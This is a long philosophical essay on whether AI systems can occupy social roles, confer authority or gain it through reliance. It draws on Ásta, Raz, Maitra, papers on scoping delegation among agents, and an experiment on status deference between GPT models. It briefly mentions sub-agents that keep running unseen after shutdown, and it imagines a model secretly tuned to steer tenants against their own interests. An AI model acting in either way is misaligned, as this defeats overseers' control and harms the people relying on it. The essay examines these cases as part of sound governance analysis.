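Earp and colleagues stress that the relational norms model shows what people expect of each other, not whether those expectations are right. If everyone in a city expected officers to be rude to applicants, the model would include that expectation, but it would not follow that anyone should program a machine to be rude.

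AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values, and developers often treat it as satisfying people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that preferences change, conflict and depend on context, and that some are unacceptable. It proposes instead that each system be aligned with normative standards that suit its social role.

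They think developers already do this without describing it that way. When companies pay people to compare a model's answers, the raters usually say which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would personally enjoy. They are therefore judging how good it is as an answer of a certain kind.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest holding a general-purpose system to the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps them understand their options without pretending to know which is best. It respects their values, which may matter more than their immediate request, and it might refuse to help them harm someone else.

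But a good assistant isn't necessarily a good housing officer. An assistant works for the person it is talking to, and would help the carer present her claim as strongly as possible. An officer has to be fair to the carer, to the city that pays for the room, and to the next applicant, who may need it too. The proposal can allow for this because it calls for different standards for different roles.

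Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want everyone with a relevant stake to negotiate these standards. That would help with the claims a deployer fails to write down, since the hotels could have insisted on a rule about releasing rooms. It would help less with cases that none of the negotiators had thought of, or with practices that changed later.

It is less clear whom the standards would bind. A building regulation that requires a handrail on every staircase is about staircases, but it binds builders. Likewise, "the housing model must hear both sides" could be a rule about the model that binds only its developers and the city.

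Much of what Earp and colleagues write supports this reading. They address their recommendations to developers, deployers, users and regulators, but not to AI systems. They also distinguish their approach from a "second-personal" one, in which the parties to a relationship acknowledge rights and duties towards each other. They say that approach may not suit current relationships with AI, because the systems can simulate recognising such duties but can't recognise them or act because of them. If they are right, a norm for a social role can describe how the housing model should behave without giving the model a duty to behave that way.

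Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that AI systems should comply with norms, and they hope to build systems that can reason about them. That is more than a handrail can do. But a chess program complies with the rules of chess and can work out their consequences better than any person, and it still doesn't owe its opponent a legal move. To be bound by a norm, a system would have to be open to the complaint that it had wronged someone.

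The companion app Replika shows how hard it is to direct that complaint at the software. Earp and colleagues describe how an update stopped it from returning users' sexual advances, and how some users said this had done them real harm. The software had behaved as its new settings required. If anyone had broken a norm of the relationship, it was the company, which had changed what sort of partner the software would be. For now, the standards, including a duty to notice when the role has changed, appear to bind designers and deployers.

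### The functionalist reply

A functionalist about roles thinks that occupying a role just means performing its functions. In the carer's case, the functionalist can say that the city wrote a bad list of functions and should write a better one. After all, human job descriptions often end with something like "and any other reasonable duties".

| What the officer has to do | What the functionalist could add | What settles whether the system did it |
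|---|---|---|
| deal with the carer's claim | "use judgement where no category fits" | what the scheme is for |
| refuse to record late claims as withdrawn | "serve the purpose, and reject instructions that defeat it" | a view of the purpose that the manager can't simply edit |
| ring the night clerk back | "honour the claims that others acquire" | what the clerk gave up by holding the room |
| send directions to the hotel | "keep up with good practice" | what applicants and charities now rely on |

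This is a good reply because a language model, unlike older software, can at least try to follow such instructions. If it finds the carer a bed and rings the clerk back, the arguments about the four cases don't show that it has left out any part of the officer's work, so they are stronger objections to short lists of functions than to machines.

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, goes further and derives roles from lists of processes, using BFO itself. The designer lists every process that has to happen and the data each one must read or change. Processes that use mostly the same data form a role, which comes with a job description and access to only the data it needs. Either a person or an AI agent can fill the role. The agents only propose actions, and a central program accepts a proposal if it breaks none of the system's fixed rules.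 For example, if the budget is 100,000 dollars, one agent can't spend 45,000 while another spends 60,000.

Sterling designed this for work such as checking medical bills, where it is useful to know exactly what each agent may do. But Sterling concedes that the system will enforce a badly written rule and still misbehave in the real world. A rule that every grant must have one of the four category codes would shut out the carer every time. Sterling's design also allows for a human supervisor who can make decisions that break the rules, so someone may still have to deal with whatever the list got wrong.

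Some roles hardly need such a person. The timekeeper at a debating contest starts the clock, rings a bell after six minutes and stops the speech after seven. The organisers could also write a rule for interruptions such as fire alarms. The timekeeper has little purpose to interpret, few people come to have unexpected claims, and the practice may not change for decades. An electronic timer can do nearly all of the job, even though the role includes the power to end someone's turn.

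The functionalist's reply still doesn't account for two things. One is the appointment, which isn't another task. If a spectator at the debate sets the same timer on her phone, nobody has to stop speaking when it rings. The city might also test an update by running a second copy of the housing model on the same claims, with the same instructions, and filing its letters without sending them. Even the line "you are the emergency accommodation officer" wouldn't distinguish the two copies, because both would have it.

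The other concerns who controls the standard. "Use judgement" and "serve the purpose" make the list complete only by referring to something outside it, which is what a good housing officer would do. That matters little while those lines are there, but suppose the city finds judgement slow and expensive and deletes them. The model then performs its narrower assigned function perfectly when it closes the carer's file. If the scheme still exists for people with nowhere safe to sleep, the carer can complain that the office has failed to do its job. She would have no grounds for complaint if the role were nothing more than the current list.

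## Whether a language model can confer authority on others

The housing office could also have its model appoint someone else to a role. Suppose an applicant whom the model refuses can appeal the same night to a case reviewer, who has the power to reverse the refusal. The council keeps a list of trained people willing to do this, and every evening the model appoints one of them. Tonight it writes to a retired officer that she is the case reviewer until eight in the morning. At midnight she reverses a refusal and sends the applicant to a hotel. The night clerk has to hand over a key only if the model's message made her the case reviewer.

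The model might contribute to her authority by exercising a power that the council gave it, as a manager does when he hires someone. Or its own recognition of her as the reviewer might help to make her the reviewer, much as a group made Sally its boss by waiting for her. A model could exercise a power it was given even if its recognition could not help to give anyone authority.

### Ásta's conferral schema

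The philosopher Ásta sets out a general account of conferral in *Categories We Live By* (2018). On her view, a social property is a status that other people confer on someone, and it consists in constraints on what she can do in some context and things it enables her to do. Her main illustration comes from baseball. A pitch is a strike because the umpire calls it one, while trying to judge whether the ball passed through the strike zone. Ásta calls the feature that the conferrer is trying to detect the base property. Her schema has five parts:

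| Part of the schema | A strike in baseball | The model's appointment of a case reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| the conferred property | being a strike | being tonight's reviewer, with power to reverse refusals |
| who confers it | the umpire | the model, if the council has authorised it to |
| the act or attitude | the umpire's call | the letter of appointment |
| the conditions | during a game | on a night when the scheme is open |
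| the base property | the ball's path through the strike zone | having the training and no connection to the applicants |

Ásta distinguishes institutional properties from communal ones. Only someone with authority can confer an institutional property, and they must do so through an explicit public act. The property brings rights and duties. People with informal standing confer communal properties, such as being popular at school, and their attitudes and behaviour may be enough to do it. A communal property brings influence but no rights. If the hotels fell into the habit of listening to anyone the model praised, that person would have a communal status, and the night clerk would have no duties to her.

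The conferrer only has to think that the base property is there. VanKammen and Rea explain in *A Dilemma for Conferralism* that "perceive" in Ásta's account doesn't imply that the perception is correct. If the model misreads the list and appoints someone whose training has lapsed, she is still the reviewer, just as a pitch wrongly called a strike is still a strike. A council that disliked this could make up-to-date training a condition of the appointment, so that the appointment would be void without it. The council would be wise to decide this beforehand, because otherwise nobody will know which of the model's mistaken appointments are valid.

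Even if people can confer a status by mistake, they may have a reason to track base properties. Roth (2021), in *The Stability of Social Categories*, suggests that these properties make a status stable enough to take seriously. They give people a standard for conferring it correctly and something to coordinate on. Roth discusses a fashionable London set who decide what counts as upper class, apparently based only on what they currently favour. He doubts that being upper class in this sense would be a genuine category if their tastes were erratic. The housing model could choose at random among the people on the list without causing this problem, since they all have the training. If it sometimes appointed people who weren't on the list, for no discoverable reason, applicants would soon stop treating "case reviewer" as meaning much.

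The model's appointment of a reviewer fits Ásta's schema fairly well, but conferrers are supposed to be *trying* to track the base property, consciously or not. If language models don't try to do anything, the model isn't a conferrer in Ásta's sense. The appointment could still succeed, as a grant can, if the council resolves that whoever the model names is the reviewer, but then the council would be the conferrer.

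### What an appointer can pass on

A power to grant rooms doesn't include a power to appoint others to grant them. Lawyers have an old maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, that a delegate cannot delegate. They usually treat it as a presumption, and whoever gave the power can set it aside. The model can therefore appoint a reviewer only if the council has said, or at least implied, that it may.

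Engineers who build systems in which AI agents hand work to other agents tend to assume that an agent may delegate and to concentrate on limiting how much. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) borrows the idea of delegation from contract law. A human delegates authority to an agent, which may pass parts of it to other agents, sometimes only under a condition, such as that the work concerns a particular region. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a chain of principals p₀, p₁, …, pₙ, in which p₀ is a human and each of the others receives its authority from the one before. The scope S of each principal is

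S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

If scopes are lists of actions, the symbol ⊓ picks out the actions that appear on both lists. Suppose the night officer may read claims, book rooms and cancel bookings, and the housing model's role covers reading claims and booking rooms. The model may do both of the things in its role. If it starts a second model whose role covers booking rooms and paying invoices, the second model may only book rooms, because paying invoices isn't in the first model's scope. No agent can have a power that the human at the top lacked. The software around the agents does this calculation, so an agent can't widen its own scope. The software also enforces six ceilings, including one on the length of the chain and one on irreversible effects, which can fall but not rise from one agent to the next.

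*Delegation as Data* (2026) describes a working demonstration that uses Cedar, a language for writing access rules, with an AI agent called OpenClaw. The agent can give its sub-agents limited authority, but it can't alter the rules. Each delegation is data to which the existing rules apply. The council's arrangement for reviewers works similarly, since the council wrote the rule and the model supplies a name.

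However, the rule that scope can only narrow suits tasks better than offices. The reviewer can reverse the housing model's refusals, which the model can't do itself, so the model couldn't appoint her if her power had to come out of its own scope. In many countries, the head of state appoints judges but can't try a case, because the law fixes what judges may do and the head of state only helps determine who they are. The council could likewise define the reviewer's powers itself and let the model choose who has them. The model would then confer authority on the retired officer, because she has it as a result of the model's letter, but it would not determine what that authority was.

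Offices also last longer than delegated tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents may keep running unseen after the agent that started them is shut down, and recommends shutting them down too. That is sensible for a sub-agent booking rooms, but a judge doesn't lose her post when the president who appointed her leaves office, and the reviewer should not lose hers because the city restarted a server. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a middle course, in which an agent shared by several others keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authorisation is still valid.

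Long chains create another difficulty, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the transitive delegation problem. Suppose the officer authorises one night in a hotel for a family. The housing model summarises this for a second model, which tells a third to "book the room". The third model books a week, using a login that identifies the software but not the officer. The hotel can check that the login is genuine, but it can't trace the booking back to what the officer authorised. The proposed remedies are to record the whole chain, narrow the scope of authority at each step, tie the authority to a particular task and leave evidence for an audit. *Authorization Architectures* presents these as an intuition shared by a few early proposals, not a settled consensus. *Risks and Controls* adds that no agent should treat another's output as proof of authorisation,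 and that agents should check again before each sensitive action.

These rules limit the damage from a bad delegation but don't help the model choose a good delegate. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent may be able to do a task and have permission to do it without knowing enough to judge whether another agent is capable or trustworthy. The paper suggests that such an agent consult an outside verifier before delegating anything. Similarly, a model that appoints people may decide claims well without knowing who would make a fair reviewer, which is a good reason for the council to draw up the list.

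### Access, permission and power

Engineers often use "permission" for whatever the software will let an agent do, which is better called technical access. Access, permission and normative power can all come apart:

| Situation | Technical access | Permission | Normative power |
|---|---|---|---|
| a sub-agent with an old login can still open the register of grants | yes | no | no |
| a model saves draft letters in the case files, as its instructions require | yes | yes | no |
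| the reviewer's login fails, so she reverses a refusal in a handwritten letter | no | yes | yes |
| the reviewer grants her nephew a room, which the rules forbid but don't make void | yes | no | yes |

The third case assumes that the city's rules accept a decision in any written form. If only entries in the register counted, the reviewer would still hold her post but couldn't use its power until someone fixed her login. A city can therefore make access a condition of using a power, and many do so by moving their procedures online.

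*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) distinguishes authority as a social fact from authority as a "machine fact", meaning what a system will enforce, and treats the difference as a practical problem for companies. The two come to differ because different teams maintain them. Staff have made up for the mismatch by using their judgement, but an AI agent may act on whatever the system allows. Shariff proposes a score for the gap between an organisation's official and actual lines of authority, but has not yet tested it. He also draws on the sociologist Max Weber to separate the right to give a command from the probability that anyone will obey it. For example, every hotel in the city might honour the entries made by the sub-agent with the old login, even though it has no right to make them.

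### Where the chain of appointments ends

The retired officer is the reviewer because the model appointed her, the model could appoint her because the council had authorised it, and the council has its powers under a statute. VanKammen and Rea argue that chains like this are fatal to Ásta's account:

1. Every social property is one that somebody with authority or standing has conferred.
2. Authority and standing are themselves social properties.
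3. So everyone who confers a social property must have received their authority or standing from someone else.
4. There have only ever been finitely many people, so the chain can't go back forever. It must either stop at someone whose standing nobody conferred, which contradicts the first two premises, or go round in a circle.
5. A circle doesn't help, because nobody in it can confer anything until they have standing.

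In baseball, the umpire's authority comes from the league. The league seems to get its authority from players, coaches, umpires and fans, since it would stop functioning as an authority if they all stopped recognising it. But the league also confers baseball authority on many of these people. VanKammen and Rea consider whether the members of a group could confer standing on one another simultaneously, and reply that this would still be circular. They also think Searle's account of cases like Sally's doesn't explain why a group's treatment of someone makes her its leader, unless the group already has a standing that nobody conferred.

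The argument is a serious problem for the claim that *all* social properties are conferred. For a city, the weaker claim that its officers need an appointment is enough, and it allows the chain of appointments to end in something else. VanKammen and Rea discuss the reply that the chain ends with people who merely behave as if they had standing. They reject it because it would mean giving up genuinely normative authority, which they think is too great a loss. But de facto authority doesn't require that kind of standing, so it can rest on how people behave. Legitimate authority also needs a justification, but a justification isn't an appointment either.

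If the chain ends in behaviour, perhaps a model's behaviour could be part of that end. The philosopher Brian Epstein distinguishes what grounds a social fact from what anchors it. The model's letter grounds the fact that the retired officer is the reviewer. The anchors are whatever makes it the rule that such letters appoint reviewers. Epstein denies that collective acceptance adequately explains anchoring, and gives examples of anchoring without it. If he is right, a pattern of use might also help to anchor a rule, so showing that a language model can't accept anything wouldn't show that it can't help to anchor one.

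Suppose the hotels and the city treasury all use language models to handle their correspondence, and the models honour the reviewer's letters. She could achieve very little if they stopped, so their behaviour matters to her. But a hotel's owner can change its model's instructions, and until the owner does, it is natural to say that the hotel, rather than its model, recognises the reviewer. To test whether the models' recognition counts in its own right, we can imagine that the people withdraw theirs. The council abolishes the scheme and the hotels leave it, but someone forgets to switch off the models, which go on appointing reviewers and booking rooms among themselves. Anyone they appoint then is not a case reviewer in any practical sense, because hotel staff would turn away an applicant that person had approved.

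The claim that models can confer authority would be harder to dismiss if a community of models traded on their own account, with no people directing them. If they all treated one model as the arbiter of their disputes, its rulings would determine who got what. Whether those rulings created any duties would depend on whether models can owe one another anything.

### An experiment on status among language models

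Models might also recognise authority in one another without anyone planning it. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested something close to this by adapting a 1972 experiment with pairs of enlisted Air Force men. Each man judged whether a pattern contained more black or white, saw his partner's answer and could change his own. The researchers misled the men about their partners' rank, and the supposed rank affected how often they deferred, although rank was irrelevant to the task.

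In Barkett's version, two instances of a language model each rated how positive a film review was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Barkett then gave each instance information about its partner, showed it both ratings and asked for a final one. In the last prompt, Barkett told both instances that it was legitimate to consider their partner's judgement and that only accuracy mattered. An instance counted as deferring if it moved its rating by more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating.

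In a pilot, Barkett described the partners' credentials, such as a doctorate and years of experience. The lower-status model deferred only 6 percentage points more often than the higher-status one, a difference that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.23). Barkett then made one model the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement took precedence. The main experiment paired GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with either a copy of itself or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often each model deferred.

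| Pair | Labels | First model (GPT-4.1 nano) | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| same model | first senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| same model | equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| different models | first senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| different models | first junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| different models | equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| different models | none | 75.8% | 75.4% |

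With two copies of the same model, the labels produced a gap of 35 percentage points. Compared with the equal-status pair, the junior gave way about 15 points more often and the senior about 18 points less often, so the labels affected the senior at least as much as the junior. Each condition had about 500 trials, although the thesis gives the number as 50 where it describes its methods.

Barkett concludes from the mixed pairs that differences in ability override status. The figures don't support this very well. When the labels were equal, the stronger model deferred almost as often as the weaker one, which would be odd if they could tell which was better. Both may have deferred more than in the same-model pairs because different models disagree more often. Two copies of one model will often give the same first rating, and a model that already agrees with its partner can't move towards it.

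Barkett's explanation of the failed pilot is more convincing. Telling a model whose judgement takes precedence amounts to instructing it how to weigh the two ratings, whereas telling it that its partner has a doctorate only gives it information. OpenAI trains its models to follow instructions, and they followed this one. The junior model was therefore obeying Barkett at least as much as deferring to the senior. Neither model had any part in deciding that there would be a senior, or which model it would be.

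The deference also doesn't show authority, because the models were adjusting their estimates to be accurate, and nothing the senior wrote could have given the junior a duty. Similarly, a walker who takes a stranger's advice about the way to the station defers to her, but he would do nothing wrong by going the other way. Deferring to someone doesn't give them rank either, so an airman in the original experiment who deferred to a supposed officer didn't make his partner an officer.

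A better test of whether models can create positions among themselves would give a group of models a long job to divide over many rounds, with no labels or instructions about precedence at the start. The group would be treating one model as holding a position with limits if the others came to follow its assignments even when they would have chosen differently, ignored the same message from any other model, and objected when it went beyond assigning tasks. Even then, they might be reproducing what they had read about human groups. Barkett admits this is possible in his own experiment too, whose models had almost certainly trained on texts about the 1972 study.

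Barkett's result does bear on whether recognition by models could help support the case reviewer. A few words in a prompt more than halved how often GPT-4.1 nano gave way to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Shariff argues that AI agents shift power within an organisation towards whoever controls their objectives and permissions, and controlling whom they recognise seems to bring power in the same way. If a hotel's manager can make its booking model honour or ignore the reviewer's letters by adding a sentence to its prompt, the manager is the one the city has to persuade.

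## Whether being relied on gives a model authority

Six officers at the housing office share the night shifts and can never agree on who should do which. Tom pastes everyone's preferences into a general-purpose chatbot and reads out its answer, which gives Priya Friday and Saturday. She reluctantly accepts. Within a few months, the officers settle any argument about the rota by asking the chatbot. It may now have some authority, even though the council never appointed it and no rule mentions it, because nobody appointed Sally either.

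### Expertise, influence and authority

Suppose a surveyor tells the officers that the ceiling of a hotel room is about to fall. Because she is an expert, her report gives them a reason to believe the room is unsafe. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) calls this theoretical authority, as opposed to practical authority, which gives people reasons to act. The officers will stop using the room because the ceiling might fall, not because the surveyor has any say over bookings.

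Influence is broader than expertise. A newspaper that keeps printing stories about a hotel may turn the officers against it without telling them anything new. A manager with de facto authority only has to say that the hotel is off the list, and even an officer who likes it will treat the matter as settled. The manager's authority is legitimate if there is also a good justification for his having it.

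A chatbot could therefore shape every rota without having any authority, if the officers followed its suggestions only because they found them sensible, as they might follow a good recipe.

### Maitra on acquired authority

The philosopher Ishani Maitra's "Subordinating Speech" (2012) is about racist abuse. When a legislator under apartheid declared that black people could no longer vote, his office gave the words their effect. A man who abuses an Arab woman on a train has no office, but Maitra thinks his words can sometimes lower the woman's standing too, because people can acquire authority without having a position.

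Her example is a group of friends who want to go hiking but can't settle on a plan. Andy loses patience and starts assigning tasks. Nobody objects, and everyone does what he asks. Maitra thinks Andy had no authority to assign tasks when he started speaking, but acquired it once nobody objected and it became clear that the others would comply. She calls this licensing. The friends needn't like Andy's choices, as long as they keep their doubts to themselves. Similarly, the other passengers on the train may license the abuse by staying silent. Maitra claims only that this can happen.

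She also describes speakers who get their authority from someone else's position. The chatbot might have had this kind of authority if the manager had told staff to use it for the rota, but he didn't.

The chatbot may have a licence like Andy's, since it gave Priya the shifts, nobody objected, and she worked them. But Tom read out the answer, so the officers may instead have licensed him to settle the rota however he liked. One way to tell is to see what the officers do when Priya asks the same chatbot the same question and it gives the shifts to Tom. If they still go by whatever Tom reads out, the authority is his, but if they go by the first answer, whoever asked for it, his role no longer matters.

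Even then, the chatbot might have no more authority than a coin. A team that tosses a coin to decide who works the late shift accepts the result, but nobody thinks the coin is in charge. Andy differs from a coin partly because he can take the initiative, for example by noticing that nobody has booked the bus and telling someone to do it. The chatbot would be more like him if it had access to the office calendar and wrote on Tuesday, without being asked, that Priya was ill and Tom was on duty, and if Tom then went in.

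What people are silent about also matters. According to Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, to command someone is to communicate an intention to put them under an obligation by that very communication. Perhaps a chatbot can't intend this. But even if it can, Priya's silence didn't authorize an order if she took the chatbot's answer for a suggestion and had no objection to it.

*The authority of hate speech* agrees with Maitra that bystanders can help to give a speaker authority through what they do and fail to do. *Reverse hate speech pragmatics and the authority problem* argues that bystanders' silence explains less when members of historically oppressed groups verbally attack members of oppressor groups. If a teenager on a train calls a banker a parasite and everyone stares at their phones, it would be odd to conclude that the banker has lost any standing. The paper proposes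 instead that some speakers already have informal social authority.

Andy's friends could let him tell them what to carry, but they couldn't let him commit somebody else's car. Similarly, the housing officers' silence could matter for the rota because the manager lets them arrange their own shifts. But however faithfully they follow the chatbot, they can't authorize it to decide who gets a room, because that power isn't theirs to give away.

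### From habit to status

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a shared habit, such as the officers' tea at ten, from a rule that people accept. People who accept a rule criticise anyone who breaks it and think the criticism is justified. The same distinction helps separate reliance on the chatbot from acceptance of a status.

| What happens | If relying on the chatbot is a habit | If its answers have a status |
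|---|---|---|
| Tom arranges his own shifts without asking it | nobody minds, as long as someone covers each night | the others say he can't just do that |
| an answer looks unfair | the officers work out a better rota | they grumble, but work the shifts until they have agreed on a change |
| another chatbot produces a different rota | they use whichever seems better | the second rota doesn't count |
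| it suggests who should get a pay rise | they might find this interesting | they say it is only for the rota |

There is no exact moment when a habit becomes a rule, and Maitra accepts that licensing has fuzzy boundaries too. The number of times the officers have followed the chatbot doesn't determine whether they have a rule of following it. They could follow it for ten years out of laziness, or adopt the rule on the first evening by agreeing that its answer would be final.

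The signs in the right-hand column are also easy to misread. If Priya misses her Friday shift, somebody else has to work it, and the others would be just as annoyed if a coin toss had given her the shift. Their annoyance shows that the chatbot's answer counts as the rota and that each officer can demand that the others keep to it. It doesn't show that the chatbot has any power, since a banknote can also have a status while the powers that come with it belong to someone else. Brown could say that the chatbot holds a very small office, while a defender of the attribution view could say that the officers have bound themselves through a chatbot. Long reliance can therefore have the same effect as an appointment, but it doesn't settle their disagreement.

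### Raz's service conception

Whether the chatbot's authority would be legitimate is a separate question. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how subjecting one's will to someone else's could ever be justified. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities are there to help people do what they already have reason to do. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its main parts:

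- **Dependence thesis:** an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- **Normal justification thesis:** an authority is legitimate if people are likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to them by accepting its directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
- **Independence condition:** this holds only for matters on which it is better to comply with reason than to decide for oneself.
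- **Pre-emption thesis:** a directive replaces the opposing reasons that the authority was supposed to consider, and people shouldn't weigh it against them again.

Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member may have no views on inflatables, but she wants the marina to run well, and the board is better placed than she is to ensure that. If her nephew turns up with an inflatable slide, the ban gives her a reason to leave it in the car and a reason not to act on some of the considerations in favour of bringing it. Raz calls the second kind of reason exclusionary. It excludes only considerations within its scope, so the ban on toys doesn't affect whether she may bring a dog.

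An authority also needs certain capacities. Rabanos and Spaić take two from Raz: an authority must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to tell what a directive requires without weighing up the reasons it was meant to settle. They add a third, the capacity to issue directives at all. If the chatbot answers "Priya has Friday", it would meet the second requirement, but "share the nights fairly" would not, because the officers were arguing about what was fair.

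In "Authority, Law, and Morality" (1985), Raz also requires a directive to be someone's view of how people ought to behave, or at least to be presented as one. This condition is harder for a chatbot to meet. If it assigns Friday to Priya at 9:00 and to Tom at 9:05, given the same facts, it is doubtful that either answer is anyone's view. But presenting the directive as someone's view is enough, and the office could present the chatbot's answer as its own. On Rabanos and Spaić's reconstruction of Raz, authorities also claim to be justified in demanding compliance. A chatbot that ends every rota by offering to make changes makes this claim only weakly, if at all.

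### A tenant who does better by following the model

Marta's landlord has told her to be out by Friday. Under her city's rules, a tenant who leaves before a court orders her to counts as having made herself homeless and usually can't claim emergency housing. But a tenant who stays may have to pay court costs, and some tenants would do better to leave. Marta wants to keep her claim, avoid debt and keep her son at his school. She describes her situation to a language model, which advises her to stay.

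Suppose we could look at 100 tenants in her position and see which choice would have served each of them best. These figures are invented:

| | The tenant's own judgement is right | The tenant's own judgement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 50 | 35 |
| The model is wrong | 10 | 5 |

Tenants who decide for themselves choose correctly in 60 cases out of 100, and those who follow the model do so in 85, so the normal justification thesis favours the model. The figures also help to explain pre-emption. A tenant who follows the model only when she agrees with it is still right in only 60 cases. She and the model are both right in 50 cases and disagree in 45, so if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she can expect to be right in 50 + 45/2 = 72.5. Unless she can tell when she is right and the model is wrong, she does best to let the model's answer replace her own weighing of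 the reasons.

The advice satisfies the dependence thesis as long as it is based on Marta's reasons. It would not if the city had secretly adjusted the model to persuade tenants to leave early and lose their claims. The independence condition probably holds too, because she would rather get a legal deadline right than decide it for herself. If she had asked whether to move in with her boyfriend, making the decision herself might matter more. So on this one question, a model that nobody appointed comes close to meeting Raz's conditions for legitimate authority over her. Placani notes that Raz doesn't think the conditions are always sufficient.

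Quigley argues in *Against Deference to Authority* that the service conception doesn't justify exclusionary reasons even by its own standard of better results. He is writing about the state, and thinks people are likely to do better with an automatic but breakable habit of obeying than with exclusionary deference. His argument also applies to Marta. Suppose that in 6 of the 10 cases where only the tenant is right, the model has made a glaring mistake, such as misreading the date on the notice. A tenant who follows the model except when it makes a glaring mistake will be right in 91 cases. Raz could reply that an authority's scope might exclude clear mistakes. But if Quigley is right, even a very accurate model may justify only a good habit of relying on it.

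Marta also can't see the table. She has one answer and perhaps a friend's recommendation. Raz holds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani doubts that they can, and argues that the normal justification thesis gives them reason only to act *as if* the authority were legitimate. People may also be unable to compare the value of choosing well with the value of choosing for themselves, or to say what choosing well would be. If staying saves Marta's claim but means another month of threats from her landlord, it isn't obvious which choice is better. The supplier could also replace the model overnight with one that is right in 55 cases, and tenants might go on relying on it for months.

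### Accuracy and standing

Suppose Marta ignores the advice and moves out on Thursday. That may be foolish, but it doesn't wrong the model, its supplier or the city. If a court had ordered her to leave and she had stayed, someone could have complained that she had disobeyed. Critics of the service conception can therefore say that it identifies whom we would be wise to follow, but not who has standing to tell us what to do.

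A defender of Raz might point to cases in which other people's safety is at stake. During a hotel fire, a guest who is a firefighter shouts that everyone should use the east stairs. The guests will get out more safely if they all do as she says, and anyone who pushes the other way endangers the rest. Here it does seem wrong to disobey her, though nobody appointed her. A model that controlled the hotel's exit signs could put the guests in the same position. But the guests arguably owe it to one another to use the east stairs, and the sign may only have made those stairs the safe ones by sending everyone there. If so, the sign affects what they ought to do in the same way as the driver's dent in the parked car did, and the model has not exercised a normative power.

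Accuracy is even less likely to be enough for public decisions. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that sound results can't completely explain democratic authority. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* similarly concludes that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Suppose the council votes 14 to 11 to give families priority for rooms, and a model produces a different order that would leave fewer people on the street. If the officers quietly adopted the model's order, residents could object that they had elected the councillors to decide this, and even someone who got a room as a result could make the same objection.

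Raz's defenders can appeal to the independence condition, since it may be more important for a city to set its own priorities than to get them exactly right. This is a fair reply, but in making it they concede that being right more often doesn't entitle the model to decide.

### Reasons and a route of challenge

Another objection is that people are entitled to reasons for a public decision and a way to challenge it. The service conception might seem to conflict with this, because a directive can be binding without stating its reasons. Placani explains that rules are "opaque" in Raz's sense, so people can't tell from the ban on inflatables what is good about leaving them at home. But members of a yacht club can presumably ask the board why it made the rule, and choose a different board if they don't like the answer. An applicant whose claim the city refuses needs to know why, if only to decide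 whether to appeal.

A city can provide both by having the model state which rule it applied to which facts, and having an officer hear appeals. This works well for a system that the city has openly put in charge of claims, provided the stated reasons are the real ones. It works less well for a chatbot that nobody appointed. Suppose an officer privately asks a chatbot about each claim and signs whatever it recommends. The applicant appeals to a colleague, who asks the same chatbot. Both letters carry a human name and neither mentions the chatbot, so the applicant doesn't know what she would have to challenge. Informal reliance can give a system power without anyone having decided what limits it should have.

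*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that a trial of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot powered by ChatGPT that answered questions about UK government websites, gave OpenAI a "concerning and perhaps illegitimate power" over people's ability to deal with public services. A chatbot that only answers questions can't refuse anyone a benefit, but if it wrongly tells someone that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, and so have no refusal to appeal. The paper also argues for assessing a system's legitimacy before discussing its benefits. On Raz's view, that order is impossible, because an authority's legitimacy depends partly on how much it helps people.

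### A survey of deference to AI

Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, studied who is inclined to defer to AI. They use "algority" for the tendency to grant algorithms epistemic authority that might otherwise go to human experts. People with this tendency accept a system's outputs as convincing claims about what is true, and therefore about what it is better to do.

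They surveyed 610 people in Italy between November 2022 and January 2024, starting with computer science students in Milan and spreading the questionnaire from there. More than 60 per cent were under 26. They used items from established scales to measure attitudes to authority, trust in automation, and belief that automated systems perform almost perfectly. They then asked hypothetical questions. If you were falsely accused of a crime, would you rather be tried by a judge, a jury, an AI, or people using an AI? Who should decide on your mortgage? If your navigation system directs you left and the friend you are visiting says right, which way do you turn?

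People who trusted automation more were somewhat more inclined to defer to AI. Trust correlated most strongly with attitudes to replacing experts, at 0.26, which accounts for roughly 7 per cent of the variation in the ranked answers. The correlation was 0.22 for expecting AI to make fewer errors than experts, 0.18 for the criminal trial and 0.16 for the navigation system. Belief in near-perfect automation showed a similar but generally weaker pattern. In the trial scenario, respondents who wanted people to judge them with an AI's help trusted automation slightly more than those who wanted people alone.

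Respondents with more respect for authority were slightly less willing to have an AI involved in the trial (rank correlation −0.11). This was the only significant result among the nine correlations with respect for authority. If the nine were independent, there would be a 37 per cent chance of at least one significant result by luck. The options for the trial also don't run clearly from less to more deference, which makes the correlation hard to interpret.

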